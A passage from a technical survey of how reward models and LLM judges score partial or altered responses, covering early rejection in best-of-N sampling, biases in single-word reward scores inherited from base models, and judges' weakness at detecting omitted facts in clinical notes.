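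The streaming monitor recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, and with the largest model it did better than the standard classifier on complete text. It detected over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. This supports training on partial text, but the labels differed from those in PARGS. Li and colleagues used a language model to find the harmful sentences in each response, and labelled only the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. A harmless opening therefore kept a harmless label even if the response later became harmful, whereas PARGS labels the opening of a losing response as losing too.

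Labels like these are easier to assign for harm than for quality. Once a response has given dangerous instructions, later text can't take them back, so a moderator can often reach a verdict before the response ends. Later text can still raise or lower the quality of a response, for example when a helpful opening leads to a wrong answer.

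## Discarding weak candidates early on the strength of partial scores

Partial scores can also save computation. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores the finished responses, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The method needs no retraining, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) put practical values of N at 4 to 128, but note that competing with the best trained models may take 1,000 to 60,000 responses. If the score of an unfinished response predicts its final score, a system can stop generating most of the low-scoring responses early.

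### Speculative Rejection

Sun and colleagues' method, Speculative Rejection, works in four steps:

1. The language model starts writing a very large number of responses at once (5,000, say), more than the GPU could hold if they all reached full length.
2. When the GPU's memory is nearly full, the reward model scores every response as it stands.
3. The system drops the lowest-scoring fraction, for example half, which frees memory.
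4. The remaining responses continue until the memory fills up again. When all the survivors have finished, the system returns the one with the highest final score.

One test prompt asked how to hack into someone's bank account. After 256 tokens, a response that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 and one that began to explain scored −1.88. Their final scores were 8.19 and −0.50, so the order stayed the same. Sun and colleagues also found that, for 1,000 responses to a single prompt, dropping every response that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and kept the winner. A real system can't use this cutoff, because the winner's partial score isn't known in advance.

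They found that partial and final scores for the same prompt correlate positively on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of test instructions. They plot these correlations but don't report an average, and they expect the strength to vary from prompt to prompt.

The reduction in compute is better evidence that the partial scores contained information about the final ones. With Llama-3-8B, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one. Each GPU could complete 120 responses at a time, so best-of-N needed 1,920 to 3,840 complete responses. If the partial scores had been random, the survivors would have been ordinary samples, and too few to match the best of 1,920.

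The same reward model chose the responses and measured the improvement, so Sun and colleagues also ran a test with a different reward model and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the responses with those from best-of-120. Averaged over three language models, Speculative Rejection won against best-of-120 66.2% of the time, and best-of-3,840 did so 62.9% of the time. With Mistral-7B, however, best-of-3,840 had the higher win rate, at 76.1% compared with 69.4% for Speculative Rejection.

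Speculative Rejection also compares short responses that have already finished with long ones that have not. Training on complete responses doesn't determine how a reward model scores prefixes, so the model could give every unfinished response a lower score for lacking an ending. Speculative Rejection would then keep a mediocre short answer and discard a better long one before it was finished. Steering methods such as ARGS avoid this problem because they mostly compare prefixes of the same length.

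### A yardstick for correlations

Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, describe a simple model that shows how much correlation to expect just from the text that the partial and final versions share. Suppose that a score is the sum of $L$ independent increments, one for each token, all with variance $s^2$. Let $S_\tau$ be the score after $\tau$ tokens. The two scores share only the first $\tau$ increments, so their covariance is $\tau s^2$ and their correlation is

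$$\rho = \frac{\tau s^2}{\sqrt{\tau s^2}\,\sqrt{L s^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{L}} = \sqrt{f}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the text written so far. The correlation is 0.5 after a quarter of the text, 0.71 after half and 0.87 after three quarters. Reaching 0.8 takes 64% of the text.

A score that only adds up the merits of the text so far would reach this baseline correlation without predicting anything about the rest. A much higher correlation suggests that early tokens matter more than later ones, or that the reward model's score reflects signs of what is coming. A much lower one suggests that the partial scores contain noise that later disappears.

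A correlation can also be converted into the chance of putting two candidates in the right order. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this chance is

$$P(\text{correct order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, 0.71 gives 75% and 0.9 gives 86%, while guessing gives 50%.

### Studies that found high correlations

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* used 50 prompts from HH, responses of up to 128 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, and a small reward model trained on ordinary preference data. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after 32 tokens and 0.97 after 96. The first figure almost exactly matches the yardstick for a quarter of the text, and the second is well above the 0.87 expected at three quarters. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, rose from 0.42 to 0.84, which means the share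 in the right order rose from 71% to 92%.

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of 0.81 between the scores of the first 100 tokens and of the full response. They sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. Some responses had fewer than 100 tokens, so their partial and full texts were identical and received the same score. Including these responses raises the correlation without showing that the reward model can predict the score of a longer response from its first 100 tokens.

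Pooling different prompts can also raise the correlation between partial and final scores, and Wang and colleagues appear to have calculated one correlation for all their prompts together. Suppose that the arbitrary constant $C(x)$ in a reward model's scores varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and that partial and final scores vary independently within each prompt with a standard deviation of 1. The constant contributes $2^2 = 4$ to the covariance, and each score has a variance of $4 + 1 = 5$, so the pooled correlation is $4/5 = 0.8$. The partial scores in this example contain no information about which response to a prompt will be best. A system that discards candidates compares only responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within prompts.

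Cheshmi and colleagues used process reward models to score steps of mathematical solutions halfway through, then used these scores to predict the score at the end of the step. The halfway scores explained 63% of the variation in the final scores for one model and 72% for another, equivalent to correlations of 0.79 and 0.85. In a separate test, the correlation was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. These correlations are high, but the final score is only for the current step, so they don't show that a halfway score predicts whether the whole solution will be correct.

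### TreeBoN's objection

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea behind Speculative Rejection, although Jiahao Qiu co-wrote both papers. It calls the partial scores of ordinary reward models "chaotic and not accurate".

Part of their evidence comes from tracking a response's score sentence by sentence. In an explanation of statistical variance, the score fell by 6.13 after the words "you can use the following formula:" and then rose by 10.11 over the next ten segments. The fall makes sense if the reward model scores the text as a finished answer, since an answer that stops before giving the formula is a bad one. But in another response, the score rose by 3.05 after the single word "Example:", which is just as abrupt an ending.

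Swings like these don't rule out a useful correlation. In the model behind the yardstick, the score also moves up and down at random, and the correlation is still 0.71 at the halfway point. But the swings do mean that the exact stopping point matters. Speculative Rejection stops when memory runs out, so one candidate may end at a colon and another at a full stop.

Qiu and colleagues also took responses to one AlpacaFarm prompt, cut each to a third of its length, and scored both versions with a reward model from the ARGS project. They found "barely any correlation" between the two sets of scores. Moving the cut back to a more natural break helped only slightly.

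| Study | Responses | Text scored | Correlation | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | 50 prompts | 32 of up to 128 tokens | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | 50 prompts | 96 of up to 128 tokens | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Wang and colleagues | Five per prompt | First 100 tokens | 0.81 | Depends on length |
| Cheshmi and colleagues | Mathematical solutions | Half of a step | 0.79 and 0.85 | 0.71 |
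| Qiu and colleagues | One prompt | A third of the response | Almost none | 0.58 |

The studies conflict less than they seem to. A near-zero correlation for one prompt is compatible with a positive average over 100 prompts, especially if the correlation varies between prompts, as Sun and colleagues expect. The studies also used different reward models. Qiu and colleagues limited responses to 192 tokens in this test, so some of the "full" responses were probably unfinished too. That could have made the final scores noisy, which would lower the correlation even if the partial scores were good. Qiu and colleagues' result still shows that a developer can't assume a useful correlation for every reward model and prompt.

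### What happened when the scores guided a search

Qiu and colleagues also compared the final responses of an early version of Speculative Rejection with those of best-of-16, allowing both about the same number of tokens. GPT-4 preferred the early version's responses 49.7% of the time at a maximum length of 192 tokens and 48.8% at 384. The test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the early version started with only 19 candidates and dropped 30% of them. With perfect forecasts, it would have found the best of its 19 responses, and the best of all 35 responses from the two methods is among those 19 with a probability of 19/35. It would therefore have had the higher reward just 54% of the time, about 4 points above chance, and the test's margin of error was 2.9 points.

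Their own method, TreeBoN, discards more aggressively. It writes 128 openings, keeps the best 32, writes four continuations of each, and repeats this until the responses are complete. To score the openings, it uses a language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that people preferred, and TreeBoN measures this change token by token:

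$$r_{\text{partial}}(x, y_{1:K}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{k} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_k \mid x, y_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{1:k-1})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, and the factor $1/k$ gives early tokens the most weight. For each score used to guide the search, the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting response to one from best-of-128. The margins of error are again about 2.9 points.

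| Score used for the search | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| DPO-based score | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |

With an ordinary reward model, the search did about as well as best-of-128. Its partial scores probably still helped, because a search that discarded openings at random would usually do worse than best-of-128. Its 128 final responses would share a few openings, so they would be less varied than 128 independent ones, and the best of them would usually be worse.

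The advantage of the DPO-based score at 192 tokens may have little to do with scoring partial text. Best-of-128 with an unweighted version of this score, which discards nothing early, won 64.9% of comparisons at that length. At 384 tokens, best-of-128 won only 51.3%, so the tree search helped at that length. By 768 tokens, the two scores in the table worked about equally well.

### Losing the best candidate

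A method can order most pairs correctly and still discard the best response. Correlation measures how well the partial scores order all the candidates, and much of that correlation can come from separating bad responses from decent ones. For the question about hacking a bank account, a reward model may easily distinguish refusals from instructions but be unable to predict which refusal will turn out best.

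The risk also depends on how many candidates survive. The table shows the approximate chance of discarding the best of 1,000 responses in a single cut, assuming partial and final scores are jointly normal.

| Candidates kept | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 3% | 0.1% |
| Top 10% | 35% | 9% |
| Top 1% | 79% | 52% |

Dropping the worst half is fairly safe even when partial and final scores are only modestly correlated, because the best response is usually so good that its partial score is at least average. Identifying the best response early is much harder, and with a correlation of 0.71, keeping only the top 1% discards it more than half the time. This may still be worthwhile if the computation saved is used to generate more candidates, since the second or third best of 5,000 can easily beat the best of 120.

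Cheshmi and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for this risk:

$$P(\text{best candidate discarded}) \le (N-1)\, e^{-\Delta^2 / 4\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the expected partial scores of the best candidate and its closest rival. The guarantee assumes that the expected partial scores already rank the candidates correctly, which is much of what needs to be shown. The bound is also informative only when the gap is large. With 64 candidates and a gap of $2\sigma$, the bound is 23, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A gap of $5\sigma$ lowers it to 12%, but the two best of 64 candidates will rarely be that far apart. Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge that a high correlation doesn't guarantee a large gap.

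In their experiments, discarding too many candidates lowered accuracy. They applied early rejection to beam search, keeping a quarter of the candidates at each step of a solution. The table shows accuracy on SAT mathematics questions with a seven-billion-parameter process reward model.

| Language model | When candidates are discarded | 4 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | End of each step | 37.1% | 43.1% |
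| Llama-3.2-3B | After 32 tokens of a step | 30.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | After 64 tokens of a step | 32.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | End of each step | 37.9% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | After 32 tokens of a step | 41.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | After 64 tokens of a step | 45.7% | 53.5% |

Cheshmi and colleagues report that early rejection cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with no loss of accuracy, but Llama's accuracy fell by up to 6.3 points with four candidates, where only one survives each cut. Comparing settings with equal accuracy is fairer. Llama reached 38.8% accuracy both with 8 candidates and no early rejection and with 16 candidates and a cut after 64 tokens, but the second setting used 42% less computation.

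Qwen's improvement is surprising, because a partial score that was just a noisier version of the end-of-step score should not make the answers more accurate. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that early rejection lets Qwen explore more lines of reasoning, but both versions of the search keep the same number of candidates. Another possible explanation is that the end-of-step scores predict correct answers poorly. If so, a partial score's high correlation with them is weak evidence that it is useful.

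### How early a good response stands out

Early rejection works best when good and bad responses differ from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a strong model, Qwen2.5-72B, write the opening of a response and the weaker Gemma-2-9B write the rest. Gemma's own responses had an average reward of 0.147, and Qwen's had 0.151. When Qwen wrote no more than the first eight tokens, Gemma's responses reached 0.150. One prompt asked for an account of a specific event, which Gemma declined to give. When the response began with "A few years ago", Gemma described an event in detail and got a higher score. This is stronger evidence that openings affect final scores than a correlation would be, because Wang and colleagues changed the opening and then scored real completions.

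In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in each preference pair to the same percentage of their length, kept the original label, and trained a two-billion-parameter reward model on the shortened pairs. They tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table shows its accuracy after training on four datasets.

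| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Training on the first 40% or 50% of each response worked about as well as training on the whole response. The SHP results suggest that this isn't limited to text written by language models. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the information about which response people prefer is near the beginning.

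This makes early forecasts more plausible, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward models forecast well. Qi and colleagues trained their reward models on shortened responses, while Speculative Rejection uses models trained on complete ones. There were also large changes in individual categories that don't show in the averages. When Qi and colleagues cut the Skywork responses to 40% of their length, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%.

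Length may explain part of the result. If two responses have 400 and 200 tokens, their first halves have 200 and 100, so a reward model can still learn to favour the longer one. Cutting both to the same number of tokens would remove the difference in length. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses can improve benchmark results while moving a model further from what people value.

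## Scoring every one-word answer with ten reward models

Unlike a prefix, a single word can be a complete response if the question asks for one. Christian and colleagues asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the response. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Scoring every token identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring ones with certainty.

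Nine of the reward models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with two billion parameters. Each of the ten gave some spelling of "love" one of its four highest scores. Otherwise the models often differed, even when they came from the same developer. Ray2333, for example, had released a small Gemma-based model and a small Llama-based one. The Gemma-based model gave high scores to "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. It gave its lowest scores to violent words, slurs and obscenities. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, followed by words that included "opportunity" and "discovery", and gave most of its lowest scores to pieces of computer code, such as ".assertFalse".

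"Love" is a natural answer to the question, but much of the vocabulary consists of fragments that don't answer it at all, such as parts of words, punctuation and code like ".assertFalse". It therefore matters which findings depend on these fragments.

### Scores for fragments

In all ten models, most tokens score low and a few score much higher. Christian and colleagues suggest that this long right tail may suit RLHF, which depends most on telling the best responses apart. But the vocabulary alone could produce the tail, because nearly every token is a bad answer to the question and a few are good ones. Any competent grader's scores would have this shape.

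Some scores for fragments are clearly wrong as grades. A larger Llama-based model from Ray2333 ranked an end-of-text marker second and the code fragment ".Nullable" sixth, ahead of "happiness". These scores correctly describe that reward model, but they don't show that anyone would want such an answer.

Still, for every pair of models, the rankings of the tokens they share are positively correlated, so the scores are not random. Christian and colleagues found that two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in agreement among the 45 pairs: how close the models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, and whether they had the same base model, meaning the language model the developer built the reward model from. They concluded that reward models inherit quirks from their base models.

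This regression only weakly supports that conclusion, because the factors overlap. The three highest-ranked models were all Gemma models with 27 billion parameters, and the next three were all Llama 3.1 models with eight billion. When the regression also included developer and size, the effect of the base model was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Christian and colleagues also looked for longer responses with extreme scores. They could not score every longer response, so they used greedy coordinate gradient, a method other researchers had developed to find prompts that bypass a chatbot's safety training. It starts from filler text such as "x x x", uses the reward model's gradient to find promising replacements for each token, and keeps swapping tokens to push the score up or down.

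The small Gemma-based model gave its highest single-token score, 4.56, to "LOVE". The search found a three-token response that scored 9.45: two asterisks (the code for starting bold type), "LIFE" and a full stop. "LIFE" alone scored no more than 3.86. If the scores were grades, the difference would mean that over 99% of people prefer the version with stray asterisks, which is absurd.

The longer responses had themes similar to those of the single tokens. High-scoring strings mentioned love or said that the answer was subjective, and low-scoring ones contained code and sometimes the name of a religious group. But the search was for extreme scores among all possible strings, and most of the strings it found were ungrammatical, so the results are poor evidence of how the reward model ranks ordinary sentences.

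### Scores for ordinary words

Christian and colleagues also restricted the analysis to words from two sentiment lists, which excludes most fragments. One list rates words from −5 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). When the question asked for the greatest thing, more positive words got higher scores, as they should. In eight of the ten models, scores also changed more with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing, negative words scored higher, and in five models scores changed more with sentiment among negative words than among positive ones.

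Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, who pay more attention to attractions when choosing between two holidays and to drawbacks when deciding which one to cancel. They worry that asking raters to pick the better of two responses makes reward models less sensitive to differences between harmful ones. But the pattern could also come from sensible grading, since "theft" and "drizzle" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing, and it hardly matters which is worse. Testing their concern would require complete responses that are harmful to different degrees.

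"Depends" and "impossible" scored well for both the best and the worst thing, which is reasonable because they are possible answers to either question.

Words that are more common in English also tended to score higher. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant effect of this kind, before and after adjusting for the words' sentiment.

| Question | Frequency alone | Adjusted for sentiment |
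|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Positive words tend to be common, which could explain much of the effect for "best" but not the effect for "worst", where positive words are bad answers. Christian and colleagues suspect that pretraining, in which the base model learns to predict ordinary text, makes the scores depend on word frequency. They compare this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often.

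Alternatively, the reward models may have learned the effect from human choices. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes research that found a "typicality bias" towards familiar text in human preference data. Its own finding gives some support to pretraining as the source, because the later stages of training made a language model's writing more predictable but barely changed how much the model favoured predictable writing as a judge. However, reward models may differ from LLM judges in this.

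An ordinary word is the whole answer, with no missing part that could receive credit, so it is reasonable to read its score as a grade. The scores also don't look like forecasts. Christian and colleagues compared them with language models' next-token probabilities, where "The" and "A" often ranked high because they can begin a longer answer. Neither word was among the top twenty tokens of any reward model.

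### Comparison with 1.8 million human votes

Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human opinion using data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 people had cast 1.8 million votes on 7,530 items. The reward models scored each item's name as an answer to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The names averaged two words, and all were meaningful phrases.

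The average Kendall's tau between the human ranking and a model's ranking was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, a typical model put about 65% of pairs of items in the same order as the voters. The models agreed more with each other than with the voters, with an average tau of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Chance alone would rarely move a correlation over this many items by more than 0.02, so the scores contain some information about what people value.

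The reward models agreed with voters better on the 100 items that people ranked highest (a correlation of 0.19) than on the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). Christian and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models are less sensitive to bad answers. But with only 100 items, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the disagreements were large:

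| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Christian and colleagues say that the models undervalue nature, but a rank of 320 is still in the top 5%. The voters also saw pictures, answered a slightly different question, and were not a representative sample. These differences could explain a moderate disagreement, but probably not a fall of more than 5,000 places.

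The low rank of "Black people" fits a wider pattern in the single-token scores, where names of minority groups were often near the bottom. Christian and colleagues think this is a side effect of training reward models to avoid harm. If people mostly reject responses that mention a group because those responses are hateful, a reward model may learn to penalise the group's name.

The low scores are harder to interpret. Many group names scored low as answers to both the best and the worst thing, so the models did not simply associate these groups with bad things. One model's lowest combined scores included "Whites" and "Germans" as well as "Jews" and "Africans", and other models' included "Republicans" or "Democrats". Minority groups were more common in these lists, but part of the effect may be a general penalty for naming any group, which is sensible when the question asks for the worst thing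 ever. To measure bias against a particular group, researchers would have to compare its score with the scores of similar groups.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model's agreement with human votes may come from its base model rather than from training on human preferences. Language models can already predict that people like love and dislike murder before anyone trains them as reward models. The follow-up study *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the base model's influence remains after that training.

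They gave ten Llama- and Gemma-based reward models 54 versions of the original question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from dictionaries that psychologists use to study values, rather than the whole vocabulary. One dictionary separates agency, which covers individual achievement ("success", "skills"), from communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends"). For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Code fragments can't explain them, because the comparison used only real words.

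The same difference appeared in the language models' own probabilities for these words, including those of the versions that had only been through pretraining. To find the largest differences between two language models across the vocabulary, Christian and colleagues had to deal with fragments again. The obvious measure is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities of a token. But if one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, even though neither model would ever write it. They therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

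$$\frac{p + q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities from the Gemma and Llama models. The meaningless token now scores about 0.000000003. Among the 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings, and scored the vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models in agency and communion scores was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and then persisted. Because only the base model differed, this is the strongest evidence for inheritance from the base model, much stronger than the earlier regression.

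More training data reduced the gap, and Christian and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 pairs or more are needed to mitigate it. But a Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest amount of data they tried. The Ray2333 models also had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may preserve the base model's values too. If so, the contrast between "love" and "freedom" may be larger in these models than usual.

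The training experiments measured the gap with a single question and appear to have used one run per setting, so they don't show how much the gap varies by chance. The follow-up comes largely from the same team and examines the same ten public reward models, so it is not an independent replication. It does cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who found that differences between base models were largest at the start of RLHF and never fully disappeared.

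These results show that a model's prior can influence scores for ordinary words as well as for the unfamiliar inputs that Hase and colleagues discussed. Inheritance also makes it more plausible that the frequency effect comes from pretraining, but the follow-up did not test this. Researchers could test it by measuring the effect at each stage of reward model training. The effect should be strongest at the start if it comes from pretraining, and should grow during training if it comes from preference data.

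### From single words to full responses

Reward models rarely score one-word answers in practice, so a developer needs to know whether the same biases affect full responses. Two studies of language models give reason to doubt that they do. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short, artificial tests of gender and occupation bias with realistic tasks such as writing bedtime stories, and found no correspondence between the two across seven language models. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that adding even a little context can change a measured bias, so tests without context may underestimate, overestimate or mischaracterise it.

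Reward models show social biases on fuller text, but not always the ones their scores for single words would suggest. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that they match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models on pairs of texts in which one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Twelve significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none favoured the reverse. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the reverse. The seven that favoured the reverse ranked highest among the models with a RewardBench score. A low score for a group's name therefore doesn't imply that a highly ranked reward model will favour racial stereotypes about that group.

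There is a little evidence that the base model also influences how reward models score full responses. Fein and colleagues mention earlier work in which reward models ranked text from language models of their own lineage slightly higher on average. This could reflect a familiar style, however, and doesn't show that a reward model that prefers the word "freedom" also prefers advice that values freedom.

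A direct test would use pairs of complete responses that differ in one respect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested features such as length, structure and jargon this way, and found that models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time. For agency and communion, a researcher could write two versions of career advice of the same length and style, one emphasising independence and the other friendship. If the single-word results carry over, Llama-based reward models should choose the advice about independence more often than Gemma-based models trained on the same data. Human judgments of the same pairs would show which models were closer to people's preferences.

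For group names, the two responses could differ only in the group they mention. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) similarly adds a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of the same response. Users rarely see responses that begin this way, so it would be better to change the group's name where it occurs naturally, such as in a short biography. The researcher could then check whether the names that score lowest as single words also lower the biographies' scores. The test should include majority groups and cover many topics, because a reward model might penalise a group's name in a list of the greatest things but not in a biography.

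## Judges shown answers that are cut short or have facts removed

A developer can tell an LLM judge to look for missing information, so its grades might show a deleted sentence's contribution better than a reward model's scores do. This works only if the judge detects that something is missing.

### Clinical notes with known gaps

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests how judges handle missing information in medical notes. Some clinics use AI scribes to draft patient notes from recorded consultations. In three published audits, missing information made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors in such notes. The usual automatic check is a judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems.

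The test needed notes that were complete except for one known gap. Fox and colleagues first compared 98 existing reference notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. They therefore made their own pairs in four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts that a transcript establishes, without seeing any note, and three other models check the list.
2. The researchers use the list to repair the reference note, which gives a clean note.
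3. They add, alter or remove one fact to make a flawed copy.
4. For removals, models from different families check that the fact has gone as intended and that the note still reads naturally.

The last step rejected many pairs. Almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed. Fox and colleagues also made partial removals. If a note records a penicillin allergy, a complete removal deletes every mention of it. A removal that leaves a fragment trace might keep the words "rash in childhood". One that leaves a restatement trace might delete the allergy from the patient's history but keep a later sentence that mentions it.

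The main test used 293 omissions and 202 additions or alterations, from 112 consultations.

### Eight judge designs

Fox and colleagues built eight judges from the same GPT-family model by varying three settings. Each judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or both faithfulness and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers used either a single answer from the judge or a combination of eight.

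Each judge graded the flawed note and its clean twin separately. If $s_{\text{flawed}}$ and $s_{\text{clean}}$ are the two grades, the measure of success is

$$D = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{clean}})$$

A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that always gives both notes the same grade gets 0.5.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Additions and alterations | Omissions |
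|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

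All eight judge designs did well on additions and alterations, with results from 0.792 to 0.944, but reached only 0.500 to 0.634 on omissions. Results near 0.5 are expected from the four faithfulness judges, which were not told to look for missing facts. The other four were told to look for them, and the best of these still reached only 0.634.

Asking about completeness mostly made the judges flag more notes, with or without omissions. With a single yes/no answer, the faithfulness judge flagged 9.6% of the notes with omissions and 8.9% of the clean notes. Adding completeness raised these figures to 40.3% and 31.8%, so the judge flagged too many clean notes for a clinic to use it.

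The next table breaks down the omission result for the best design.

| Type of omission | Pairs | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | 150 | 0.690 |
| Fragment trace | 86 | 0.607 |
| Restatement trace | 57 | 0.526 |
| Critical fact | 151 | 0.683 |
| Supporting fact | 103 | 0.586 |
| Peripheral fact | 39 | 0.568 |

The judge did better when less of the fact survived and when the fact mattered more. These two patterns overlap, because 57% of the complete removals involved critical facts, compared with 39% of the restatement traces.

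Two of the designs showed a similar gap when Fox and colleagues ran them on a Gemini model. Both scored about 0.95 on additions and alterations, but they scored only 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

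A likely explanation, from the 2025 benchmark AbsenceBench (Fu et al.), is that a deleted passage leaves nothing for a language model's attention to draw on. Models found many more of the omissions when a placeholder marked each gap. How text is removed therefore matters for judges, as it does for classifiers. A judge may react to a placeholder but overlook an unmarked deletion of the same words.

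### Deletions that receive no credit

Comparing a clean note with the same note minus one fact is leave-one-out attribution. The credit for the fact is $s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{flawed}}$, and $D$ is the chance that this credit is positive, with a credit of zero counting as half.

Fox and colleagues report the share of ties for the two scoring judges that checked completeness, which is enough to work out what the credits would have been:

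| Credit for the removed fact | Asked once | Asked eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 27% | 43% |
| Zero | 63% | 41% |
| Negative | 10% | 16% |

If a judge's score doesn't change when a passage is deleted, the passage gets no credit, whatever it was worth. With a single score, almost two-thirds of the facts got no credit. Asking the judge eight times separated many of the scores that had been tied with and without the fact, but some moved in the wrong direction, and the share of facts with negative credit rose from 10% to 16%.

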